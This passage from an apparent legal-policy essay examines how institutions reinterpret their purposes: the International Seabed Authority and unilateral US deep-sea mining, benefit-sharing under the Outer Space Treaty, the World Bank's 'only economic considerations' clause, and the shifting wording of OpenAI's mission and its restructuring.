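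The case against a freedom to mine is stronger now than it was in 1980. Nearly every other state accepts the Authority's control, which is evidence that the rule has become customary law binding on non-members. The 2023 agreement on high seas biodiversity also lists the common heritage principle, though alongside the freedoms of the high seas. A state that has signed a treaty is also not supposed to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Washington's best reply is that it objected from the start, since a state that persistently objects to a new custom may not be bound by it.

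Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, avoids that argument by separating the common heritage bargain from environmental law. He argues that even if Part XI does not bind the United States, customary duties to prevent pollution and assess impacts in advance do, and that sediment will spread beyond the licensed site.

### The Authority's response

In 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaching their obligations, which include accepting the Authority's control over mining in the Area. Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026. All of them reported no problems, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and TOML then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a branch of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that had never heard a contentious case. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*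 (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, stresses that the Chamber's orders of 18 July did not decide who was right. The Chamber told the Authority to explain the inquiry's procedure to the two companies, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Nauru, now officially called Naoero, presented the orders as a unanimous decision in NORI's favour, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

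Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract by five years. Greenpeace had warned that companies would treat a lack of consequences as permission to mine unilaterally. It also alleged that TMC USA had used data NORI collected under its contract with the Authority. France, Germany and several other members said for the record that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Their statements should stop anyone from later citing the extension as acquiescence.

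The applications in Washington overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of areas reserved for the Enterprise. The Enterprise's interim director-general, Eden Charles, said that Pardo would be turning in his grave if those areas were compromised. Members condemned unilateral mining but could not agree to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on it. Malta, Pardo's country, is to coordinate work on possible questions before the 2027 session.

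No court is obviously able to hear a challenge to an American licence on these grounds. The United States is outside the convention's dispute system and ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. An American court could decide only whether NOAA followed American law. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from TMC USA, a step short of a licence. The groups allege that the agency withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

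Other companies are following. In June NOAA found that an application from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. substantially complied with the act's requirements (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). American officials told the Authority in July that they had not approved anything yet. In August the government published TMC USA's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*).

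An American permit would not settle who owns the nodules. Article 137 of the convention forbids its parties to recognise rights in minerals taken from the Area outside the Authority's system. The Metals Company has planned to process nodules in Japan, a party to the convention, so the Japanese government may have to decide whether nodules mined under an American permit can lawfully belong to the company that lands them.

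## "Benefit of all countries" and the mining of the Moon and asteroids

An international authority decides who may mine the seabed, and it must share the proceeds. The United Nations' *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 has a purpose clause almost as generous as the seabed regime's, but no institution to apply it. Article I requires that the exploration and use of outer space, including the Moon, be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, and declares these activities "the province of all mankind". Under Article II, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or "by any other means".

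Neither article mentions mining, and in 1967 nobody had brought back lunar soil. According to Christol, the negotiators meant to set general principles and knew that later practice and agreements would build on them. Space agencies and companies now hope to turn ice near the Moon's poles into water, oxygen and rocket fuel, and some want to mine asteroids for metals.

### Three readings of Article I

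Many developing countries have read Article I as a duty to share gains. The treaty's preamble expresses the belief that space activity "should" benefit all peoples, but the drafters used the stronger "shall" in Article I. They also replaced "all mankind", the phrase in the 1963 Declaration of Legal Principles, with "all countries", and added the words about economic and scientific development. Those words would be odd if a poor country could benefit only by launching its own missions. However, the article does not state how much a country must share or with whom, which the seabed convention takes pages to set out.

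Others read the clause as a duty not to exclude anyone. The article's second paragraph makes space free for all states to explore and use without discrimination, and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. On this view, the benefit is the opportunity to explore and use space. Canada took this position in April 2026 before the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee. Its delegate argued that "province of all humankind" means that space is open to everyone, and that everyone can therefore use its resources (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, automatic transcript). The weakness of this reading is that the first paragraph then adds little, since the second already guarantees access.

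The weakest reading treats the first paragraph as a statement of aspiration. The paragraph places a duty on "the exploration and use of outer space" in general, without saying who owes what to whom, and a court could not easily tell whether a state had complied. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1967, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that the paragraph did not alter the United States' right to decide how to share the results of its space activities. The other parties to the treaty never had to accept that view.

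The contrast between "shall" and "should" supports reading Article I as imposing some kind of duty. But the article has no reviewing body and no measure of compliance, so in practice a state that can reach the Moon decides for itself whether it has benefited everyone else.

### The Moon Agreement and the 1996 declaration

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to make the duty to share concrete. Its Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, a phrase diplomats were then trying to define for the seabed. The parties agree to set up an international regime for mining when mining "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's purposes is the equitable sharing of benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

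The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the text in the UN committee, as Christol notes, but neither joined the agreement. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group that wanted to build settlements in space, lobbied against it, warning that an international regime would stifle private enterprise. The Senate never voted on it. India and France signed but did not ratify. After Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, the agreement had 17 parties, not including the United States, Russia or China.

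This failure strengthened the case for reading the earlier treaty as imposing weaker obligations. Canada now argues that "common heritage" has a specific meaning found in the Moon Agreement and does not apply to the many states outside that agreement. The argument is sound, but Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which binds nearly 120 states, could still contain a duty to share. Most of those states declined only one particular way of organising such a duty.

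Developing countries tried again from the late 1980s, asking the UN committee for principles on how to apply Article I. The General Assembly responded in December 1996 with a declaration that calls on states to take particular account of developing countries' needs. It also leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in international cooperation, on an equitable and mutually acceptable basis. A rich country therefore satisfies the declaration by cooperating on terms that it and its partner both accept.

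The declaration is not binding, but the Assembly adopted it without a vote, so even the countries that had wanted more went along with it. For that reason, it is probably the best legal evidence for the weak reading. But it concerns cooperation between governments, and its drafters were not considering what a company should do with the proceeds of a mine.

### Who owns what a company digs up

In November 2015 President Barack Obama signed a law entitling American citizens, including companies, to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any resource they obtain from an asteroid or elsewhere in space. The right is subject to the country's international obligations. Congress also disclaimed any sovereignty over, or ownership of, celestial bodies, as it had done for the seabed in 1980. But the seabed act taxed miners to pay for a future sharing scheme, and the space law has no such tax.

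Two companies that hoped to mine asteroids, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, supported the legislation. Within four years other firms had bought both, and neither had reached an asteroid. The law stayed in force, and other governments copied the idea. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova's *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities* lists Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan as the other countries whose laws secure ownership of extracted resources. Luxembourg passed its law in 2017, the Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

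Luxembourg told the subcommittee in 2026 that it seeks to ensure its space resource activities benefit humanity as a whole, but its law has no mechanism for sharing proceeds. Brazil has been more cautious. Its recent space law allows resource activities, but the government does not intend to regulate them in detail without a broad international understanding.

In April 2020 President Trump issued an executive order that said the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons". The order also told the State Department to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. This preserved the argument that the United States, as a persistent objector, would not be bound by such a custom, an argument it can also make about the seabed.

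That October, eight countries signed the Artemis Accords, nonbinding principles linked to the American programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. They also note that using these resources can benefit humankind by supporting safe and sustainable operations, and by this reasoning a company that refuels its own rocket with lunar ice is already providing the benefit.

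Vietnam became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 28 October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). Russia and China have not signed. Signing requires little of a government without a space programme and may bring it a place in American missions, so fewer governments have thought hard about mining than have signed. Signatories also do not always accept the whole American position. Germany, which signed in 2023, told the United Nations subcommittee in 2026 that Articles I and II establish space as a global commons, a term the 2020 order had rejected. The Czech Republic, also a signatory, told the subcommittee that benefit-sharing must remain central to any future framework.

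### NASA buys lunar soil

In September 2020 NASA offered to buy small amounts of lunar soil from any company that could collect it. In December it chose four bids worth $25,001 in total. Lunar Outpost, a Colorado company, bid $1. The Japanese and European arms of ispace bid $5,000 each, and Masten Space Systems of California bid $15,000. Each company was to gather between 50 and 500 grams of soil, send NASA pictures of it, and transfer ownership of it to NASA on the Moon.

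NASA already had hundreds of kilograms of lunar material from the Apollo missions. Its administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said openly that the aim was to set a precedent for companies to extract and sell resources. A company can sell only what it owns, and it can own the soil only if digging it up under a national licence is not national appropriation. By paying, NASA would be acting on that reading of Article II, which the United States favoured, and other governments would have to protest or risk seeming to agree. Japan acted on the same reading in 2022, when it licensed ispace's soil collection under its new law.

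No company had transferred any lunar soil under the contracts by mid-2025. Masten went bankrupt in 2022. Two ispace landers crashed, in 2023 and 2025, and Lunar Outpost's rover could not leave another company's lander, which had come to rest on its side. The contracts and the Japanese licence are still official acts that lawyers can cite, but they are weak evidence of what the treaty means. The Vienna Convention does not exclude practice that a state arranges for the sake of its legal effect, but the practice of a few willing governments cannot establish that the treaty's nearly 120 parties agree on its meaning.

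Older conduct is more persuasive. The United States has kept the Apollo samples since 1969, and the Soviet Union kept the soil its robots brought back. In 1993 Sotheby's sold a few grains of the Soviet soil to a private buyer for $442,500. Other states did not treat any of this as appropriation. But these missions collected small samples for scientific research, which Article I protects separately, so they do not settle what a mining company may do with thousands of tonnes of ice.

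### Objections and the fishing analogy

At the April 2026 session, Russia argued that space resources are an integral part of outer space, so every rule about outer space applies to them too. If so, the ban in Article II covers ice in a company's tank as well as ice in the ground. Russia accused some delegations of trying to legalise the appropriation of minerals through national law, and criticised the zones that some countries want to declare around mining sites. Russia has no private space industry comparable to the American one, so it would lose little from a rule that holds companies back.

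The Group of 77 and China were concerned about national laws that let countries exploit celestial bodies for profit. South Africa's delegate said the UN's task was "not to validate unilateral national approaches", which cannot settle questions still in dispute between states. China, which has its own lunar plans, joined the group's statement but separately asked for a balance between the freedom to use resources and the ban on appropriation.

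The United States replied that Article II does not limit ownership of resources "removed from their place" on a celestial body, and that the freedom of use in Article I permits removing them. Defenders of this view usually compare it with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no state can own the sea. Canada added that the treaty requires national licensing, since states must authorise and supervise their companies' space activities.

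The analogy with high-seas fishing is a good answer to Russia's claim that a ban on owning a place must extend to everything taken from it. It is less convincing as a model for mining, because fish reproduce and move, while lunar ice is finite and probably concentrated in a few cold craters. A lunar miner would also need a site to itself, which is closer to occupying the place. Seabed miners need the same, and most states rejected a freedom to mine the seabed. The analogy also doesn't help interpret the first paragraph of Article I, because no rule of high-seas fishing requires the catch to be for the benefit of all countries.

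On that paragraph, the American delegate said it was "counterproductive" to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale. The seabed negotiations partly support this argument, since in 1982 governments fixed production ceilings and royalties for an industry that still does not exist. But waiting also favours the countries with the technology, because once companies have invested under national laws, their governments will have less reason to agree to share the benefits.

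The evidence is mixed under the working test for drift. The countries best able to mine have moved the treaty's meaning towards what they want, and no reviewing body has approved the change. But the text of Article II was open to different readings from the start, and dozens of governments that do not expect to mine have chosen to endorse the American one. Because Russia, Iran and others object, this endorsement is only supplementary evidence of what Article II means. A duty to share was one of several readings of Article I, and never an agreed meaning that states could drift away from. Its supporters lost ground in 1979 and 1996, but no court or committee rejected it.

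### The UN working group

Since 2022, a working group of the UN subcommittee has followed a five-year plan to produce recommended principles on space resources. Its mandate, published on the UN space office's web page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, lists benefit-sharing among possible subjects for further work. After the group's May 2025 session, the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reported broad agreement on the need for benefit-sharing but significant differences over definitions, including what counts as a space resource.

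In July 2025 the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, issued the *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, which shows how far that agreement went. They put text on which members seemed to share a general understanding in one part and the rest in another. The first part repeats that space resource activities shall be for the benefit of all humankind. Rules for sharing the benefits among states appear only in the second part, as a possible topic for a later review. That part also contains a proposal to give states and scientists a portion of what miners extract.

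The second part also includes the American reading of Article II. The proposed sentence, that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", uses the words of the Artemis Accords. If members accepted it, a statement by a group of like-minded countries would become a recommendation of the whole UN committee. According to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), members had still not reached a common understanding on it in October 2025.

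Even if states agreed on a text, the principles would not be binding. Britain wants them to use "should" instead of "shall" throughout and to state that they do not affect existing rights and obligations. It also insists that any technology transfer be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, much as the 1996 declaration provides.

In April 2026 the working group asked its chairs for a consolidated draft by early September and planned to reach consensus by 2027, according to another United Nations transcript. Martinez (2026), an observer from the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, writes in *COPUOS at a turning point* that in June members of the parent committee could not agree on a report or on an agenda for 2027. In one dispute, the United States wanted to replace the term "developing countries" with "countries in special situations". The committee has 110 members and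 decides only by consensus, so the United States can block a duty to share and Russia can block the sentence on extraction. Neither can use the committee to suspend the national laws under which companies already claim a right to what they dig up.

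## "Only economic considerations" at the World Bank

Any one member of the UN space committee can block an interpretation of the treaty. The World Bank's board can decide by majority vote what the Bank's founding treaty means, and countries with more shares have more votes. Since 1990 the Bank has taken up corruption, judicial reform and, more hesitantly, human rights under a clause that allows it to consider only economics.

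At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, governments negotiated the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the founding treaty of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's original lending arm. Under Article IV, Section 10, the Bank and its officers "shall not interfere in the political affairs of any ...", and a member's "political character" must not influence their decisions. "Only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions", and they must weigh these impartially to achieve the purposes in Article I, chiefly reconstruction and development through productive investment. Another clause requires the Bank to ignore political influences when it checks how borrowers spend loans, and a third forbids members to put pressure on its staff. The Articles define neither "political" nor "economic".

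The drafters knew the rule would be hard to keep. In February 1944 the US Treasury published answers to likely questions about the plan, including whether the Bank could avoid making political loans. The Treasury expected the Bank to lend mostly for specific projects, to work alongside private investors who cared only about repayment, and to consult an advisory council of outside experts. But it conceded that "no set of rules will of itself completely eliminate political considerations". Some of these safeguards did not last. Guaranteeing private loans never became the Bank's main business, and the advisory council has not met since 1950.

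### Who decides what "economic" means

Under Article IX of the World Bank's treaty, questions of interpretation go to the executive directors, the resident board that represents member governments. Any member can appeal to the Board of Governors, made up mostly of ministers, whose decision is final. The directors take advice from the general counsel, a Bank employee.

Changing the words is much harder than reinterpreting them. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the consent of three-fifths of the World Bank's members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16 per cent, so it can veto any amendment, though vetoes otherwise play little part in the World Bank's work, according to a yearbook from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB, 2018). Borrowing countries can also block an amendment if enough of them refuse, but they have much less chance of blocking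 an interpretation.

The US Congress understood this difference when it approved American membership in 1945. It told the country's representatives to ask the Bank for an official interpretation of whether it could lend for general reconstruction and monetary stabilisation, and to propose an amendment only if the answer was no. The Bank's directors decided in 1946 that it could.

For decades the Bank read Section 10 strictly when others wanted it to act politically. In the 1960s the UN General Assembly asked it to stop lending to South Africa because of apartheid and to Portugal because of its colonies. The Bank refused, citing the ban on political activity. The UN's legal counsel replied that the ban protected a country's internal politics and did not cover its breaches of the UN Charter.

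### How governance became economic

By 1990 the Bank's work extended well beyond dams and roads. From 1980 it made "adjustment" loans to governments short of foreign currency, on condition that they change their policies. Some conditions required governments to dismiss civil servants, restructure ministries or sell state companies. The Bank's lawyers justified these loans under an exception that allowed lending without a specific project in "special circumstances". In November 1989 a Bank study went further, attributing Africa's development problems to a "crisis of governance" and calling for a free press and respect for human rights.

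Ibrahim Shihata, the general counsel from 1983 to 1998, then set out how much of this the Articles allowed. In his memorandum of 30 November 1990, now in the World Bank's *PRDDR* archive folder, he began with dictionary definitions. He took "political" in the Articles to mean partisan or ideological, and "economic" to include the efficient management of a country's resources. On these definitions, a government's accounting rules are economic even if politicians disagree about them.

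He then argued that an economic fact remains economic even if its cause is political. A civil war could prevent a government from repaying a loan, and the Bank may consider that risk without judging the war. But the Bank may consider a political event only if it has "direct and obvious economic effects" relevant to the Bank's work. The staff must establish those effects clearly, and the effects must be preponderant, so that a minor economic side effect cannot turn a political question into an economic one.

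Finally, Shihata narrowed the word "governance". The Africa study had defined it as the exercise of political power to manage a nation's affairs. He used it to mean "good order", a system of known rules that officials actually apply and courts can enforce. He argued that investors need such rules whatever a government's ideology, so the Bank could support reform of the courts, the civil service and public auditing. The same reasoning excluded other parts of governance.

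| Subject | What Shihata allowed | What he ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Conditions on planning, reporting and waste | Choosing a government's spending priorities for it |
| Public participation | Consulting people affected by a project, or seeking a role for them in making rules that would otherwise fail | Requiring Western-style democracy |
| Civil and political rights | Considering violations that have direct economic effects, or that lead to binding Security Council decisions | Refusing a loan because of a government's record alone |
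| Party politics | Learning about a country's political situation | Favouring a party or candidate |
| Aid coordination | Telling a borrower what donors currently think | Carrying donors' political demands |

Shihata defended the exclusion of democracy by citing research showing that economies had grown quickly under many political systems. The exclusion therefore depends partly on what economists believe. If later studies found that elections reliably raised growth, the Bank would have a reason under his test to promote them. He tried to prevent this by adding that Section 10 forbids the Bank to be influenced by a member's form of government, whatever the economic argument.

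### Corruption

James Wolfensohn became president of the Bank in 1995. Human Rights Watch (2013) quotes him recalling that within days the general counsel warned him, in great secrecy, "Don't mention the 'C' word", meaning corruption. The warning was stricter than the 1990 memorandum, in which Shihata had accepted that the Bank could help restructure a civil service to reduce corruption if the government asked.

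Shihata's 1995 opinion, republished as *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003), opens with a June 1995 board meeting. Some directors had complained that Bank documents increasingly contained political judgments about borrowing countries, and they asked him where the boundary lay. The Articles gave these directors a basis for objecting, but Shihata, who answered them, had drawn the boundary himself.

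In October 1996 Wolfensohn told the Bank's annual meeting that it had to deal with "the cancer of corruption". He argued that bribery was an economic problem because it diverts money from the poor, raises the cost of projects and drives away investors. The Bank adopted an anti-corruption strategy in 1997, which let it consider corruption when deciding how much to lend, as well as police its own projects. Legally, this went only a little further than Shihata's passage on the civil service, but the practical change was large because an accusation of corruption can bring down a government.

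### Human rights

The next extension, to human rights, had less success. Wolfensohn set up a task force on the subject, but the Bank did not adopt the principles it recommended. In January 2006 Roberto Dañino, by then general counsel, issued an internal opinion. According to *World Bank, When Will It Be Human Rights First*, by the campaign network ESCR-Net, he concluded that the Articles allow the Bank to consider human rights in its development work and "in some cases require" it to do so.

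Dañino kept Shihata's argument that human rights violations matter when they have economic consequences, and added another. A state that has signed a human rights treaty has accepted an international obligation, so its conduct is no longer purely a domestic political affair. The Bank could therefore help members meet these obligations, but should not enforce them. The UN's lawyer had made a similar argument in the 1960s, and the Bank had rejected it.

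The directors never adopted Dañino's opinion. His successor, Ana Palacio, presented it as allowing, but not requiring, the Bank to act. She wrote that human rights should not obstruct the payment of loans or make business with the Bank more expensive. Bretton Woods Project (2006), a British group that monitors the Bank, criticised this position for leaving out the Bank's own part in violations. Almost a decade later, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, called the Bank "a human rights-free zone" in openDemocracy's *The World Bank* and blamed an outdated legal analysis.

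The Bank has sometimes gone beyond that analysis. In August 2023 it stopped new lending to Uganda because of a law that punishes some homosexual acts with death, saying the law contradicted its values. That reason is hard to fit into Shihata's test, which is based on economic effects. The Bank resumed lending in 2025 after agreeing with the government on measures to protect people from discrimination in Bank projects.

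### Adaptation or the wishes of large shareholders

The case for sensible adaptation starts from the Bank's purpose. A loan for schools does little if officials steal the money, and courts that never decide commercial disputes discourage the investment that the Bank is meant to promote under Article I. The Bank learned this from adjustment loans that failed because governments could not carry out the reforms. Some borrowers agreed. The 1989 study quoted President Abdou Diouf of Senegal as wanting "not just less government but better government". The Bank's own profile, *Ibrahim F I Shihata*, credits Shihata's opinions with enabling the Bank to respond to its members' rapidly changing needs.

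The strongest evidence for the other view is in Shihata's memorandum. He wrote that a proper distinction between economic and political governance might "obviate the need for the amendment of the Articles" for the members who attached particular importance to the subject. An amendment would have needed the borrowers' consent. The timing is also suggestive, because Western governments had less reason to tolerate badly run allies as the Cold War ended. In May 1990 many of them had already signed the agreement creating the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which openly commits that bank to multiparty democracy. These governments could write a political mandate into a new charter, but they had to work within the existing Articles at the World Bank.

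The distribution of votes makes this worse. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) describes repeated failures since 2008 to match votes to countries' economic weight, and finds that China, India and Indonesia still have far too few. US law has also long required the American director to oppose most loans to governments that grossly violate human rights, although Section 10 makes a government's political character irrelevant. Successive general counsel have advised that the board has no legal remedy against a vote cast for unstated political reasons.

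But the large shareholders did not get everything they wanted. Shihata refused to admit democratisation as a consideration, though campaigners in rich countries wanted it, and human rights never became a general condition for loans despite the American law. Shareholders probably had more influence over when the Bank took up governance than over what Shihata allowed it to consider.

Under the working test, the 1990 change leans towards drift. The Bank's management wanted a wider role, and nobody independent of the Bank approved it. Borrowing governments, which Section 10 protects from interference, had seats on the board, but they needed the loans, so their consent is weak evidence that they accepted the reading.

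### The complaint of mission creep

Climate change became a Bank priority without an opinion like Shihata's. The Bank adopted its first Climate Change Action Plan in 2016, and in 2023 its president, Ajay Banga, promised that 45 per cent of its funding would have climate benefits by 2025. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Q&A* that climate finance rose from 17.2 billion dollars in 2020 to 39.2 billion in 2025, or 48 per cent of the total. Climate spending is easy to justify economically, because floods destroy roads and solar plants produce electricity. A fixed share is harder to justify this way, since it commits the Bank to a proportion before staff have compared the projects.

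The US government criticized that share. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked the Bank and its sister institution, the International Monetary Fund, to return to their core missions, and dismissed their work on climate change as a vanity project (Reuters, 2025). The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, responded with *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, "Staying True" Cannot Mean Standing Still*. Later that year the Bank lifted its ban on financing nuclear power, a change the United States wanted.

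A year later Bessent (2026), in *Statement by Scott Bessent*, called for an end to the 45 per cent target, which he said moved the Bank "away from its core mission", and welcomed the coming expiry of the climate plan. He also wanted more support for gas, oil and coal.

Most of the board disagreed. In October 2025, 19 of the 25 directors had signed a letter supporting the Bank's climate work. The United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia declined to sign, and India and Japan abstained. A group led by Brazil and China, speaking for nearly 100 developing countries, wrote that the Bank "must remain firmly client-driven", which meant financing the climate plans that borrowers had chosen.

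On 29 June 2026, a day before the plan was due to expire, the Bank announced a compromise. It dropped the 45 per cent target and the earlier 35 per cent target but extended the plan. *World Bank to drop climate lending goal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Bank will keep tracking emissions and resilience. A British minister said the extension has no end date. The International Development Association, the arm that lends to the poorest countries, keeps its own 45 per cent target until 2028. An evaluation group inside the Bank will review the plan.

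The largest shareholder therefore removed a number that most directors had supported, partly because the plan needed renewal, but it did not reverse the Bank's reading of its charter. In his statement, Bessent did not argue that climate lending breached Section 10 or ask the directors for a ruling under Article IX. He even asked the Bank to promote the rule of law, a subject that Shihata had needed a long memorandum to admit. He also wanted more lending for critical minerals to diversify supply chains, which serves American industry as well as the countries with the mines. His "core mission" was a choice among the many economic subjects that the 1990 reading allowed.

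### Advice from the Bank's own lawyers

Having an internal lawyer did restrain the Bank. Shihata gave reasons that others could check, and told the directors they could not "correctly interpret" a ban on political activity as permission for it. A member that wanted the Bank to promote democracy had to argue against a written opinion from the Bank's own counsel.

The restraint was limited because nobody argued the other side. In the whaling case, Australia could question Japan's figures before judges who worked for neither government. A borrower that doubted the economic effects of judicial reform could only ask the directors, who would turn to the same general counsel. Each opinion also started from what the Bank was already doing, so adjustment lending helped justify work on governance, and that work helped justify work on corruption. Company boards that interpret their own missions are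 in a similar position and usually face fewer opponents.

The lawyers' opinions also had little force without support from management or the large shareholders. Shihata's lasted because both groups could work with it, while Dañino's had little effect after he left. In 2026, when the largest shareholder and most of the directors disagreed about the Bank's mission, they settled it by bargaining over a target.

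## OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity

The World Bank's founding treaty is very hard to amend, so the Bank's lawyers reinterpreted it instead. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its board has since both amended and reinterpreted its stated purpose.

### The wordings from 2015 to 2026

The founders' certificate of incorporation gave the nonprofit's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of artificial intelligence technology, and did not mention AGI. It said the results would "benefit the public" and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It also ruled out "the private gain of any person".

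The phrase "benefits all of humanity" comes from the Charter, a page of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. The board later put the Charter's sentence into OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and removed the certificate's reference to open source. OpenAI's side told a jury in 2026 that the company had made this change publicly in 2022, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

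American charities also describe their mission in an annual tax filing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) collects the statements from OpenAI's filings. The table lists them alongside the certificate, the Charter and the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 (Altman, *Our principles*).

| Text | Purpose | Safety | Money | Openness |
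|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 2015 | Fund AI technology that will "benefit the public" | No mention | No private gain | Open source "when applicable" |
| Tax filings for 2016 and 2017 | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
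| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Research to make AGI safe, and a pledge to assist a safety-conscious rival | "Primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but a need for "substantial resources" | Publishes most research and expects to publish less |
| Filings for 2018 to 2020 | Almost as in 2016 | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | No mention |
| Filing for 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | As in 2016 | No mention |
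| Filings for 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021, plus "safely" | As in 2016 | No mention |
| Filing for 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Altman's principles, 2026 | The same sentence | Minimise harm and build "resilience" with others | No mention | Openness about changes to the principles |

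News coverage focused on the removal of "safely", a word that had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had written of "safe" AI technology since 2016, and the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, was the first with no mention of safety. OpenAI also dropped its promise to work without a need for financial return in that filing, five years after it had started taking investors' money.

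Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. OpenAI has said that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". It has a point, since the new line is the Charter's sentence from 2018, and a tax filing is the charity's own summary, while the certificate is the text that binds it. Delaware's attorney general still describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

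### What OpenAI took the mission to require

OpenAI at first tied its mission to open release and nonprofit status. Its founding announcement said that researchers "free from financial obligations" could focus better on helping people. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, collects these statements.

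OpenAI's commitment to openness weakened first. In its filing for 2018, OpenAI left out the sentence about sharing its plans and capabilities, and in the Charter it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI made this argument publicly, and it was reasonable for technology that could do harm, but publishing less also suited OpenAI commercially because it would soon have models to sell.

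In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise capital. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. They signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. OpenAI had moved from claiming that its mission required freedom from investors to claiming that it required only limits on their returns.

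In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that these limits kept OpenAI focused on its mission. He listed the profit caps, a majority of independent directors without equity, and a rule that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft, the largest investor, had no right to AGI under its contract. The coalition pointed out that the nonprofit could therefore have subsidised access to AGI or even handed control of it to a government.

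OpenAI proposed to abandon most of these limits in December 2024. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that autumn, and Gioino reports that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

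### OpenAI's argument that the mission never changed

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to intervene. Their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and steadily weakening the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May with the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's fullest defence of its record.

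The lawyers argued that OpenAI had changed how it pursued its mission but not the mission itself. The founders had expected donations to pay for AGI, but by 2018 the board saw that computing would cost far more than any charity could raise. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The lawyers argued that a for-profit subsidiary served the mission because, without capital, OpenAI would fall behind companies that had no duty to the public. They defended the new PBC in the same way, since many potential investors had declined to buy into the unusual capped-profit structure. They also cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users as evidence that OpenAI was distributing the benefits of AI.

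Much of this is persuasive. A purpose clause usually leaves the means open, and the Charter's sentence doesn't require a cap on profits. A board that had refused all investment might have kept its mission pure but lost any influence over AGI.

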